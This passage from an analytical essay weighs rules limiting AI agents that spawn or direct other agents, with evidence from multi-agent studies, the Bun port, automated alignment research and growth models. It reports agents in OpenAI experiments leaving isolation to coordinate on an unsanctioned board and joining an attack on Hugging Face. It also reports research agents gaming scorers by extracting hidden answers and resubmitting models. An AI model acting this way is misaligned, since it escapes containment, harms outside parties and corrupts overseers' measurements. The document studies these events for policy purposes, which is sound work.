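Here C is the inference compute that a job uses, including compute used by anything its agents start, and H is the number of human decisions that go into it. Tokens can stand in for compute as long as the model stays the same. If converting a file takes 50,000 tokens, the 240 files take 12 million. If the only human decision is to start the job, r is 12 million tokens per decision. r is the same whether the root agent uses twelve subagents, the row-by-row program, or both, as long as the total number of tokens is the same.

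This is also the only definition that handles repeated sampling well. If writing one version of a difficult file takes 20,000 tokens, writing 100 versions takes 2 million, plus the tokens the model uses to compare them. Repeated sampling creates no new agent under the structural definition, and under the functional one it is unclear whether asking a model the same question 100 times counts as setting 100 tasks.

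The ratio can be high without any delegation. One agent reading a large archive by itself may use 12 million tokens and get the same score as the full migration. METR's investigation would score very high because its team of three spent about $400,000 in API credits over six days.

A developer can lower the ratio by raising H. If the engineer approves each of the twelve briefs, there are thirteen decisions and r falls to about 923,000 tokens, even though the agents do the same work at almost the same speed. The definition therefore needs to specify what makes an approval a real decision, just as the functional definition needs to specify what counts as review. It also needs a way to assign compute to the right decision. If the root agent hands the invoices to a colleague's agent, the tokens may count under the colleague's decision yesterday to start that agent. If the payments supplier's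 agent does the work, the tokens are billed to another company.

A cap on compute, like a cap in dollars, would need regular revision because newer models may do the same work with less compute.

### The July 2026 incident

In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents directed one another extensively but, as far as the published accounts show, did not create other agents. In early July, OpenAI ran cybersecurity experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and meant to work in isolation. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR relied heavily on AI agents to sort the records and warns that these agents were often unreliable, so its finer breakdowns are estimates.

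The agents on the board formed something like an organization. One agent became a major coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent by July 11, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

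The coordinator had not started the agents below it, although a chart of those assignments could look much like a tree of subagents. METR concludes that all or the vast majority of the agents in the attack got their original tasks from OpenAI's own experiments. The coordinator had taken over from an earlier agent that had the same task and less budget left, and that agent sent it a file of notes and findings. A parent agent might write a similar brief for a new subagent, but the coordinator was already running when it received the file.

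METR describes no case in which one agent started another, but this does not show that none did. None of the seven questions METR had agreed to answer covered this, and it did not search for it in any of its twelve searches of the transcripts. The closest was a search for team structures, but METR did not have time to use much of the result. In the introduction to its own technical report, OpenAI describes agents that began communicating with one another but likewise mentions none that started another.

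The changes in the number of agents are consistent with this. Many more agents joined the board as OpenAI's experiments launched further batches on July 10 and 11. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of an outside process, and activity on the board fell sharply. Agents that could start replacements might have kept the activity going. This evidence is only suggestive, since METR did not look for replacements.

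A limit on agents creating other agents would not have covered any of the coordination that METR describes. There were no spawn calls for an interface rule to count. A structural rule would have counted tens of thousands of runs, but the limit would not have applied to them because OpenAI, not an agent, had launched them.

A functional rule would have covered part of the activity, if its enforcers could read and interpret the messages. METR used rules to sort about 70,000 entries, excluding files, into five categories. About 53 percent shared information or ideas, and 27 percent were questions or requests. Only about 5 percent were coordination, which included assignments, plans and instructions to wait. Some requests presumably also worked as assignments, so the share that directed other agents is probably higher than 5 percent. METR also had agents classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents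 that joined the attack during the hour when the most new participants joined. For 25 of them, the reasons included a direct assignment or a division of labor. For 97, the reasons included wanting access to the system that would score their tasks, or information about it. Most seem to have joined for their own purposes after learning from the board what others were doing.

A resource rule would have applied earlier than any of the others. A few human decisions had launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days, so compute per decision would have been high whether or not the agents exchanged messages. The rule could have required someone to justify an experiment of that size, but it would not have addressed whether the agents should talk to one another.

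### The case that no line will work

A root agent that can run code and reach a model through an API can build a subagent from parts it has permission to use. A rule could reliably prevent this only by taking away one of those two abilities. Programmers constantly need their agents to run code, and a growing share of ordinary software depends on calling models.

There is also no obvious line between a tool and an agent. The search tool in the migration might begin with one model request that summarizes a page. Its developer could then let the model open a second page, decide when to stop searching, and run a short program to test its findings. The tool could then do most of what the billing subagent does, though no single change made it an agent. Rombaut likewise found that existing coding agents fall along a continuum rather than into distinct types.

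Which tools and agents belong to a system may also be unknown until it runs. Ibrahim and Li argue that an agent's boundary "cannot be specified at design time", because the agent can find and use other tools and agents as it works. They point to two standards that make this easier: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different vendors find and message one another. An agent that sends a request through either may get a good answer with no indication of whether a database, one model call or a thousand agents produced it.

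Developers would also adapt to a rule that counts agents. A model supplier could sample 100 answers on its own servers and return one, and a company could give a single agent a larger budget and let it work longer. These workarounds would weaken the rule most among the developers with the most to gain from AI labor, whom it was meant to restrain. The rule might stop a hobbyist from using three subagents while a laboratory used these methods to do the same work on a far larger scale.

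### A rule with imperfect edges

These arguments are convincing against any rule that depends on counting agents exactly, but less so against a rule aimed at very large uses. A government can require licenses for commercial fishing without deciding whether every person who sells a few fish is a commercial fisher, because the trawlers are not hard to identify. Large amounts of AI labor are similar in one respect. A developer can disguise a job's name and how its agents are arranged, but someone still has to supply the computing power it uses.

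How well a token threshold works depends on how use is distributed across jobs. Suppose a company runs 10,000 small jobs a day at 100,000 tokens each and ten large ones at a billion tokens each. The small jobs use a billion tokens in total and the large ones ten billion. A threshold of 100 million tokens per human decision would apply only to the ten large jobs, which use about 91 percent of the tokens. The search tool, the log-reading subagent and the 12-million-token migration would all fall below it. The company's numbers are invented, and the rule would work much less well if most AI labor came from medium-sized jobs.

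Very large uses can far exceed such a threshold. By the last part of its investigation, METR had OpenAI's permission to use up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, its team of three could have passed 100 million tokens in 15 seconds.

The threshold would also make evasion harder. To stay within it, a developer would have to divide a billion-token job among at least ten human decisions, or spread it over several accounts or suppliers. But if any click counted as a decision, ten quick clicks would defeat the rule. A company that trains and runs its own models may also have the only record of what they use. This is a serious problem for a rule aimed at AI research, because the companies doing most of that research run their own models.

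A rule could combine the functional definition with a compute threshold. For jobs above the threshold, the developer would have to show who set the tasks and what people reviewed. The rule would cover the row-by-row program and the 100 samples once they used enough compute, but not small delegations. It would miss a group of agents like the one on the message board if each agent's compute counted separately, so everything launched in one experiment would have to count as one job.

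METR's investigation would almost certainly exceed any such threshold, so applying the rule would require deciding whether METR had reviewed the work. Its staff read many messages, read selected parts of transcripts, and checked the agents' findings where they could. But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR says it had to defer to them substantially.

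## What teams of agents add over a single agent

A rule against agents organizing other agents can slow work only as much as that organizing speeds it up. A team might produce better results than one agent, or similar results sooner. Most controlled studies measure the quality of results, and they show teams doing much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others. The evidence on speed comes mainly from large projects at Anthropic, which sells the models involved and has not reported repeating those projects with a single agent.

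### Results on six kinds of task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four team designs, mostly with three or four agents. In one, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In another, agents of equal rank debated until they agreed. A hybrid design had an orchestrator but also let the subagents message one another. In the simplest design, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.

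The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, and how much the best and worst team designs changed that rate in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
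| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On financial analysis, the orchestrated team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Across all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average, but few individual results were close to that average. The small differences in the table may be noise. On the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks, each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

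The paper is inconsistent about how much compute teams and single agents used. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than a single agent. They say teams and single agents had the same reasoning-token budget, averaging 4,800 per trial. Elsewhere they report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's token budget, and that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as orchestrated teams. If the teams did use more tokens, a comparison at equal compute would be less favorable to them than the one in the table.

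Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. If that is right, teams will add less to any given task as models improve. The threshold matched the results for 94 percent of the model-benchmark pairings in the bug-fixing and command-line tests. It fits the other averages less well, since debating agents still gained on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 62.9 percent of the time. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues accounted for the relation between results from the same benchmark.

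The experiments used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. Anthropic describes its 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as particularly good at delegating to subagents and checking their work. The older results could therefore understate what teams add now, although better models also do better alone.

### Why the gains vary

The records of individual runs explain much of the difference between financial analysis and Minecraft. A single agent asked about a merger searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of steps before it had done enough research. A team could give news and regulation to one agent, the filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, because no agent needed the others' findings to start.

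A single agent made a stone wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving six pieces of stone onto a grid and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team split the task among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third did necessary work, and their messages to each other used tokens that a single agent could have spent on the task.

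Communication also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns, or exchanges of reasoning and response, that a group of n agents took in total:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget of 4,800 tokens, that leaves about 200 tokens per turn for three agents but only 31 for ten. But the formula averages over very different designs. Three agents took 11.4 turns when they worked separately and 26.1 when they debated. In a migration where each subagent converts its own files and reports once, communication should grow much more slowly than the formula predicts.

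In a separate test with up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven, while debating teams built on a stronger model did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams that built applications. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose beyond that, while total use kept rising as teams grew. These figures measure only token use, so they don't show whether a larger team would have finished sooner.

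Mistakes can also pass from one agent to the next. If one agent misreads a company's revenue and another uses the figure in a forecast, the forecast will be wrong even if its arithmetic is right. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 when the system simply joined the agents' outputs, and 4.4 when an orchestrator checked them first. These factors don't measure how often the teams failed. The unchecked teams failed on 63 percent of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single agent's 53 percent.

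### Teamwork and extra compute

Many reports that teams outperform single agents compare a team with one answer from one agent, even though the team used far more compute. Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system, in which an orchestrator sent subagents to search for information, is an early example of how large this difference in compute can be. According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its agents used 15 times more tokens. A fair test of teamwork would give a single agent a similar amount of compute, either to think for longer or to answer the question many times and take the most common answer.

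Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer, the team did no better than a single model that answered repeatedly. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget, and their average was lower in eight of the nine studies.

The reasoning behind the audit can be written as an equation. Let A be the team's accuracy, G the accuracy of a single answer, and F the best accuracy that agents could reach on the team's budget without reading one another's work:

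A − G = (A − F) + (F − G)

A − F is the contribution of teamwork, and F − G is the contribution of extra compute. Nobody can measure F directly, so researchers substitute a baseline such as a vote among repeated answers. In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues that the audit covers, single answers were right 67.0 percent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 percent, and a vote on the five agents' opening answers, before any discussion, 74.7 percent. The debate did 4.5 points better than a single answer but 3.2 points worse than the vote.

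Debate is also more expensive than it looks, because every agent has to read what the others wrote. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and let r be the fraction of the tokens in one ordinary exchange that belong to the answer rather than the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate costs as much as this number of separate answers:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 20 separate answers. With ten agents it costs as much as 65, so doubling the group more than triples the cost.

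Debate can even lower accuracy, because agents may talk one another out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with a right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents are right, that fraction changes by (1 − p)a − pb, so it rises only when p is below a/(a + b). If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, that threshold is two-thirds. A group that is 60 percent right gains 2 percentage points in a round, while one that is 80 percent right loses 4. The model unrealistically assumes that an agent's chance of switching doesn't depend on how many others disagree with it, but it suggests one reason that teams of strong models may gain less from debate.

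Discussion should help more when agents know different things. If every agent has the same text, their messages can't add information to it, although the extra thinking may still help. Splitting the information gives agents a reason to talk but doesn't guarantee success. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, debate among agents that each saw part of the evidence scored higher than a set of separate answers that used less computation, but lower than random guessing among the four options.

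*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require connecting several facts, giving each the same number of thinking tokens. Single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela argue that theory predicts this result if a single agent uses its context perfectly, because a message between agents can lose information but cannot add any. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly or when the team uses more compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit draws on this paper and on the work of Kim and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is weaker support than three separate findings would be.

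A single agent is most likely to use its context poorly on long projects. In the date-library migration, an agent working alone might lose track of an early decision about time zones as its context window filled. The controlled studies provide little evidence about work on that scale. Kim and colleagues' trials averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, while the software project in the next part used more than a million times as many tokens in total.

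A ban on spawning agents would still let a developer use the same compute for longer runs or repeated sampling. But a single agent can't work on separate parts of a job at the same time. A limit would therefore slow long jobs that divide into independent parts more than short or sequential ones.

### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes a job that was unusually easy to divide among agents. Jarred Sumner directed agents to port Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Bun's team joined the company. Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

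He first wrote a rulebook for translating Zig into Rust, talking through the unclear cases with Claude. According to Anthropic, one agent then translated three files by the rulebook, another translated them as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third used the differences to write new rules. This trial exposed two serious problems before they could spread to all 1,448 files.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the main translation from Zig to Rust into four parts, each with its own copy of the code and 16 Claude agents. The 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and two reviewing agents checked each change before it entered the code. None of the translated code compiled at first, and Claude took about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors. The whole port took 11 days and added more than a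 million lines.

Bun's test suite made this possible. It was written in a third language, so it could test both versions, and agents could find and fix failures without asking a person to check each fix. All the existing tests passed before Sumner merged the new code. Nineteen bugs that the tests had not caught appeared afterwards, and Anthropic says the team has fixed them all. The port used 5.9 billion input tokens, not counting text stored from earlier requests, and 690 million output tokens, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

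In a passage that Willison quotes, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output and having Claude change the process when something went wrong. One engineer could supervise so many agents partly because he corrected the process that produced the code instead of each file.

By a rough calculation, the agents' parallel work might have made the port about 12 times faster. One agent working at the average speed of the 64 would have needed 128 days for the two-day translation. If the other nine days stayed the same, the port would have taken 137 days instead of 11. The real speedup could be higher, because agents also worked in parallel on later stages, or lower, if a single agent would have avoided some of the duplicated work and repairs. Anthropic instead compares its migrations with projects by human engineers that it says would have taken years and cost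 $3 million to $4 million. That comparison is better evidence about AI versus people than about teams versus single agents.

In Anthropic's second example, Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, moved a program from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend using hundreds of agents. He ran the whole migration three times. After each of the first two attempts, he discarded the output and improved the rules. Without parallel agents, he might not have had time for two practice runs. But the main part of the job used only 27 million tokens, less than half a percent of Bun's total, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how much labor a project uses.

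### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Code migration is routine engineering, but an experiment at Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

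The researchers scored each method by the fraction of a performance gap it recovered. If W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is its score after training with the new method, then:

Gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, and model use and experiments cost about $18,000. They proposed ideas, trained models, sent predictions to a separate scoring program and shared their findings and code.

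The comparison with people does not isolate the benefit of a team, because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. Wen and colleagues did not run a single agent for 800 hours, or about 33 days. Nine agents made the work about 6.7 times as fast if a single agent could have reached the same result in that time. The team's advantage would have been larger if the single agent had kept returning to the same few ideas.

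The clearest result about the team is that a small amount of direction from people at the start made a large difference. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as changing how much weight to give parts of the data. In a second run, nine agents began without these directions and soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this run recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had, which puts it a little under 69 percent.

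During development, Wen and colleagues compared three ways for agents on a team to share findings. Agents did best when each had a full local copy of the others' findings to browse. They did less well when searching a shared database, because they searched only for what they already knew to look for. Wen and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and they did not test a team whose members could not share findings.

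A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), did test the effect of removing sharing. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in smaller models, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. On sycophancy, the team closed 23.3 percent of the distance to a perfect score when its members could read one another's results, and 17.1 percent when they could not.

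That six-point difference comes from one run of each kind, so it may be chance. A separate test in the same study examined the effect of removing the agents' review of earlier research, and the complete system in that test scored 29.4 percent on the same problem. If the complete systems in the two tests had the same setup, their scores differed by about as much as sharing appeared to contribute. The study also found no benefit from giving five agents different starting ideas written by human researchers, whereas different directions had a large effect in the earlier experiment.

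In both studies the agents had a score to aim at, and Anthropic says it chose the first problem because it was unusually suitable for automation. The results did not transfer reliably. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics problems but 47 percent on coding problems. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production training system, the improvement was within noise.

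### What a ban would cost

How much useful work a ban would prevent depends on whether it covers creating agents, directing them, or both. In the first alignment experiment, people launched all nine agents from a dashboard, so a ban on agents starting other agents would not have affected it. A broader ban on using another agent's work before a person has reviewed it would have stopped the agents from sharing results. In the Bun port, the narrower ban might have prevented Claude from launching translators through workflows, but Sumner could have launched the 64 agents himself with some extra work.

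Independent checking is the useful practice most at risk. Two agents with separate contexts reviewed each change to Bun, and a third settled disagreements. Chen and colleagues had one agent read the code for every proposed method and reject any that used forbidden data, while another checked that the code matched its written description. Afterwards, other agents searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In most of these cases, a research agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

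Such checks have to catch tricks like those in the earlier experiment. Agents recovered the hidden answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score changed. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the answers without using the weak model. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. A ban that removed the checking agents would leave people with far more code and records to read themselves, and they would probably read less of it than the agents would have.

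A ban only on agents starting other agents at run time could keep most of this checking, because it could allow fixed reviews. Chen and colleagues' harness sends every method to the same reviewers in the same order, so the research agent does not decide whether to start a reviewer or what to tell it. The ban would still prevent an agent from adding a reviewer when it noticed something unexpected, such as the incompatible handling of time zones in the date-library migration.

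A restriction would also make some automated safety research slower or more expensive. Chen and colleagues estimate that model use cost about $4 an hour for each agent, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent team's best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing what to measure and refining the methods that agents find.

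In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the new data had closed 65 percent of the measured safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version. These figures come from the same kind of automated audit that the agent was optimizing for, and the audit covered only ten kinds of bad behavior. If results like this hold up on broader tests, a ban that blocked such work would delay useful safety training.

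A ban might slow other AI research more than it slows safety research. Agents progress fastest when a program can score their work, and Anthropic says alignment problems are often harder to score than problems in making models more capable. Chen and colleagues likewise worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because useful feedback is harder to obtain. If they are right, teams of agents currently help capability research more than safety research, so a ban that covers both would slow capability research more. Exempting safety research could further reduce how much the ban slows it, but the exemption would be hard to enforce, because a team that tests training methods for safety can test them for capability by changing the scoring program.

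## Whether a limit would slow compounding AI labor

A cap on the number of agents would interrupt the cycle in which better models supply more research labor. How much it would slow research depends on how much the extra agents contribute and whether a laboratory can get the same labor another way.

### A simple growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work models do per unit of computing power. Let n be the number of agents doing AI research, and q the quality of each one, meaning how much it contributes. Suppose, to keep things simple, that agents do all the research. Then:

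Growth rate of A = k × A^(−b) × (nq)^p

The constant k sets the starting speed. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once A has quadrupled. The exponent p reflects the parallelization penalty, which means that adding researchers who work at the same time raises progress less than proportionally. Doubling the agents doubles the growth rate if p is 1, where there is no penalty, but raises it by about 52 percent if p is 0.6.

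Now suppose the laboratory's supply of computing power is fixed. When A doubles, each agent needs half as much of it, so n rises in proportion to A. Better software also makes each agent more capable, and q rises as A^g. If g is 0.5, quadrupling A doubles the quality of each agent. Putting both into the equation gives:

Growth rate of A ∝ A^(p(1 + g) − b)

Growth accelerates when p(1 + g) is greater than b, because each improvement then raises the rate of further improvement. A grows at a steady percentage rate if the two are equal, and at a falling rate if p(1 + g) is smaller.

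If a limit holds n at its starting number, only quality can rise. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(pg − b), so growth accelerates only if pg is greater than b.

The values p = 0.6 and b = 0.5 illustrate how the equation works and are not estimates. If g is 0.5, then without a limit p(1 + g) is 0.9 and growth accelerates, while with a limit pg is 0.3 and growth slows. If g is 1, the two figures are 1.2 and 0.6, so growth accelerates even with the limit.

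Even then, the limit causes a long delay. The table shows how long A takes to rise sixteenfold if it starts growing at a rate that would double it in 12 months. If that rate stayed constant, the rise would take 48 months.

| How fast agent quality rises | No limit on n | n held at its starting number |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 29 months | 64 months |
| g = 1 | 21 months | 42 months |

The limit roughly doubles the time in both rows. When g is 1, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 62 percent without the limit and by 7 percent with it.

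A stricter rule could cut the number of agents. With p = 0.6, a tenfold cut in n leaves about a quarter of the research effort (10^(−0.6) ≈ 0.25). If g is 1 and n stays at the lower number, A has to rise a millionfold before growth returns to its old rate. If the rule instead removes nine-tenths of whatever number the laboratory would otherwise run, A has to rise only about sevenfold, because n can keep growing. That kind of rule delays the acceleration but does not stop it.

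### How well the assumptions hold

The equation assumes that p stays the same however many agents there are. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

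Trammell proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or what he calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. Two things limit parallel work in AI research. Training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, and adding chips doesn't shorten that wait unless the new chips are faster. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new ones can start with the same knowledge and share records directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time gain.

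A crude way to add his ceiling to the growth model is to suppose that the number of agents a laboratory can usefully employ rises as A^c. Growth then accelerates when p(c + g) is greater than b. This is the original condition if c is 1, and the condition under a limit that fixes n if c is 0. With p = 0.6, b = 0.5 and g = 0.5, growth accelerates if c is above one-third and slows if c is below it, even without a rule.

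Trammell's analysis leaves three outcomes open. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts of explosive growth still hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He says researchers have barely studied which is right. One test he suggests is to give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and see when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

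If there is such a ceiling, a cap set above it would not slow anything down. But Trammell names Anthropic's agent teams as an example of parallelization technology, so a ban on agents organizing other agents could lower the ceiling. A thousand agents without an orchestrator might run the same experiment many times. People could coordinate them instead, but only as fast as people can read and decide.

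The equation also applies the same penalty to quality as to numbers, which may be wrong. Trammell treats improvement in each agent as a separate source of progress, and this includes better research taste, or judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing. One researcher with better judgment doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. If progress rises in full proportion to quality, growth under a fixed n accelerates whenever g is greater than b. With both at 0.5, growth is steady, whereas it slows in the original equation. A limit on numbers would therefore slow progress less if AI research depends more on good judgment than on the number of agents.

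Estimates of how much AI research speeds up with extra labor differ widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research guesses that overall AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, which would mean about 40 times if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood is very skeptical of that figure. If progress is modeled as work speed raised to a fixed exponent, Redwood's guess implies an exponent of about 0.43, since 5^0.43 is about 2, and Anthropic's estimate implies about 0.19. These exponents are for faster workers, and the exponent for additional workers is probably lower because they have to coordinate.

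If b is still 0.5 and p is 0.43, growth accelerates without a limit and slows with one, whether g is 0.5 or 1. If p is 0.19, growth slows for both values of g even without a limit, and a limit would slow it further.

### Compute as a bottleneck

Agents that design experiments also need chips to run them on. The growth model leaves this out, and it matters a great deal for a limit. Let L be research labor, K the computing power available for experiments, and R the research they produce together, with all three equal to 1 at the start. Economists often use this formula:

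R = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r)

How easily labor can replace compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If K stays at 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, ten times as much labor raises R to 1.8, and no amount of labor can raise it above 2. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase raises R to 4.3, and R can keep rising without limit as labor grows.

If a rule cuts labor from 1,000 to 100, research falls by 89 percent with an elasticity of 2, but by only about 1 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, because most of the agents were waiting for chips. A limit on agents would therefore slow research least where compute is already the bottleneck.

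Past spending by AI companies doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. Data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 give an elasticity of about 2.6 if compute means total computing power, but near zero if it means the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Much of the data is guesswork, and the period ends before agents did much research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

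The growth model also has only one feedback loop, in which better software leads to more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth accelerates without limit. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

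Their result suggests that the single-loop model may overstate what a limit could do. Even if a rule limited the number of agents in software research, better chips and more investment could still speed up that research. But the six-year figure comes from a simulation of full automation, which AI companies have not reached.

### Whether AI labor is already speeding up research

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that agents now do much of their research work. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labor. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

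These figures measure activity more than progress. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes a similar problem with Anthropic's measurements, which rely partly on AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI says its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which could explain some of the additional experiments. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures do.

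Anthropic uses a prototype R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. An AI leads when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured area.

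If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to supervise the work it leads.

The best outside evidence comes from an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July message board. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the weblog thezvi, quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and thinks AI is probably responsible for most of it.

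*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

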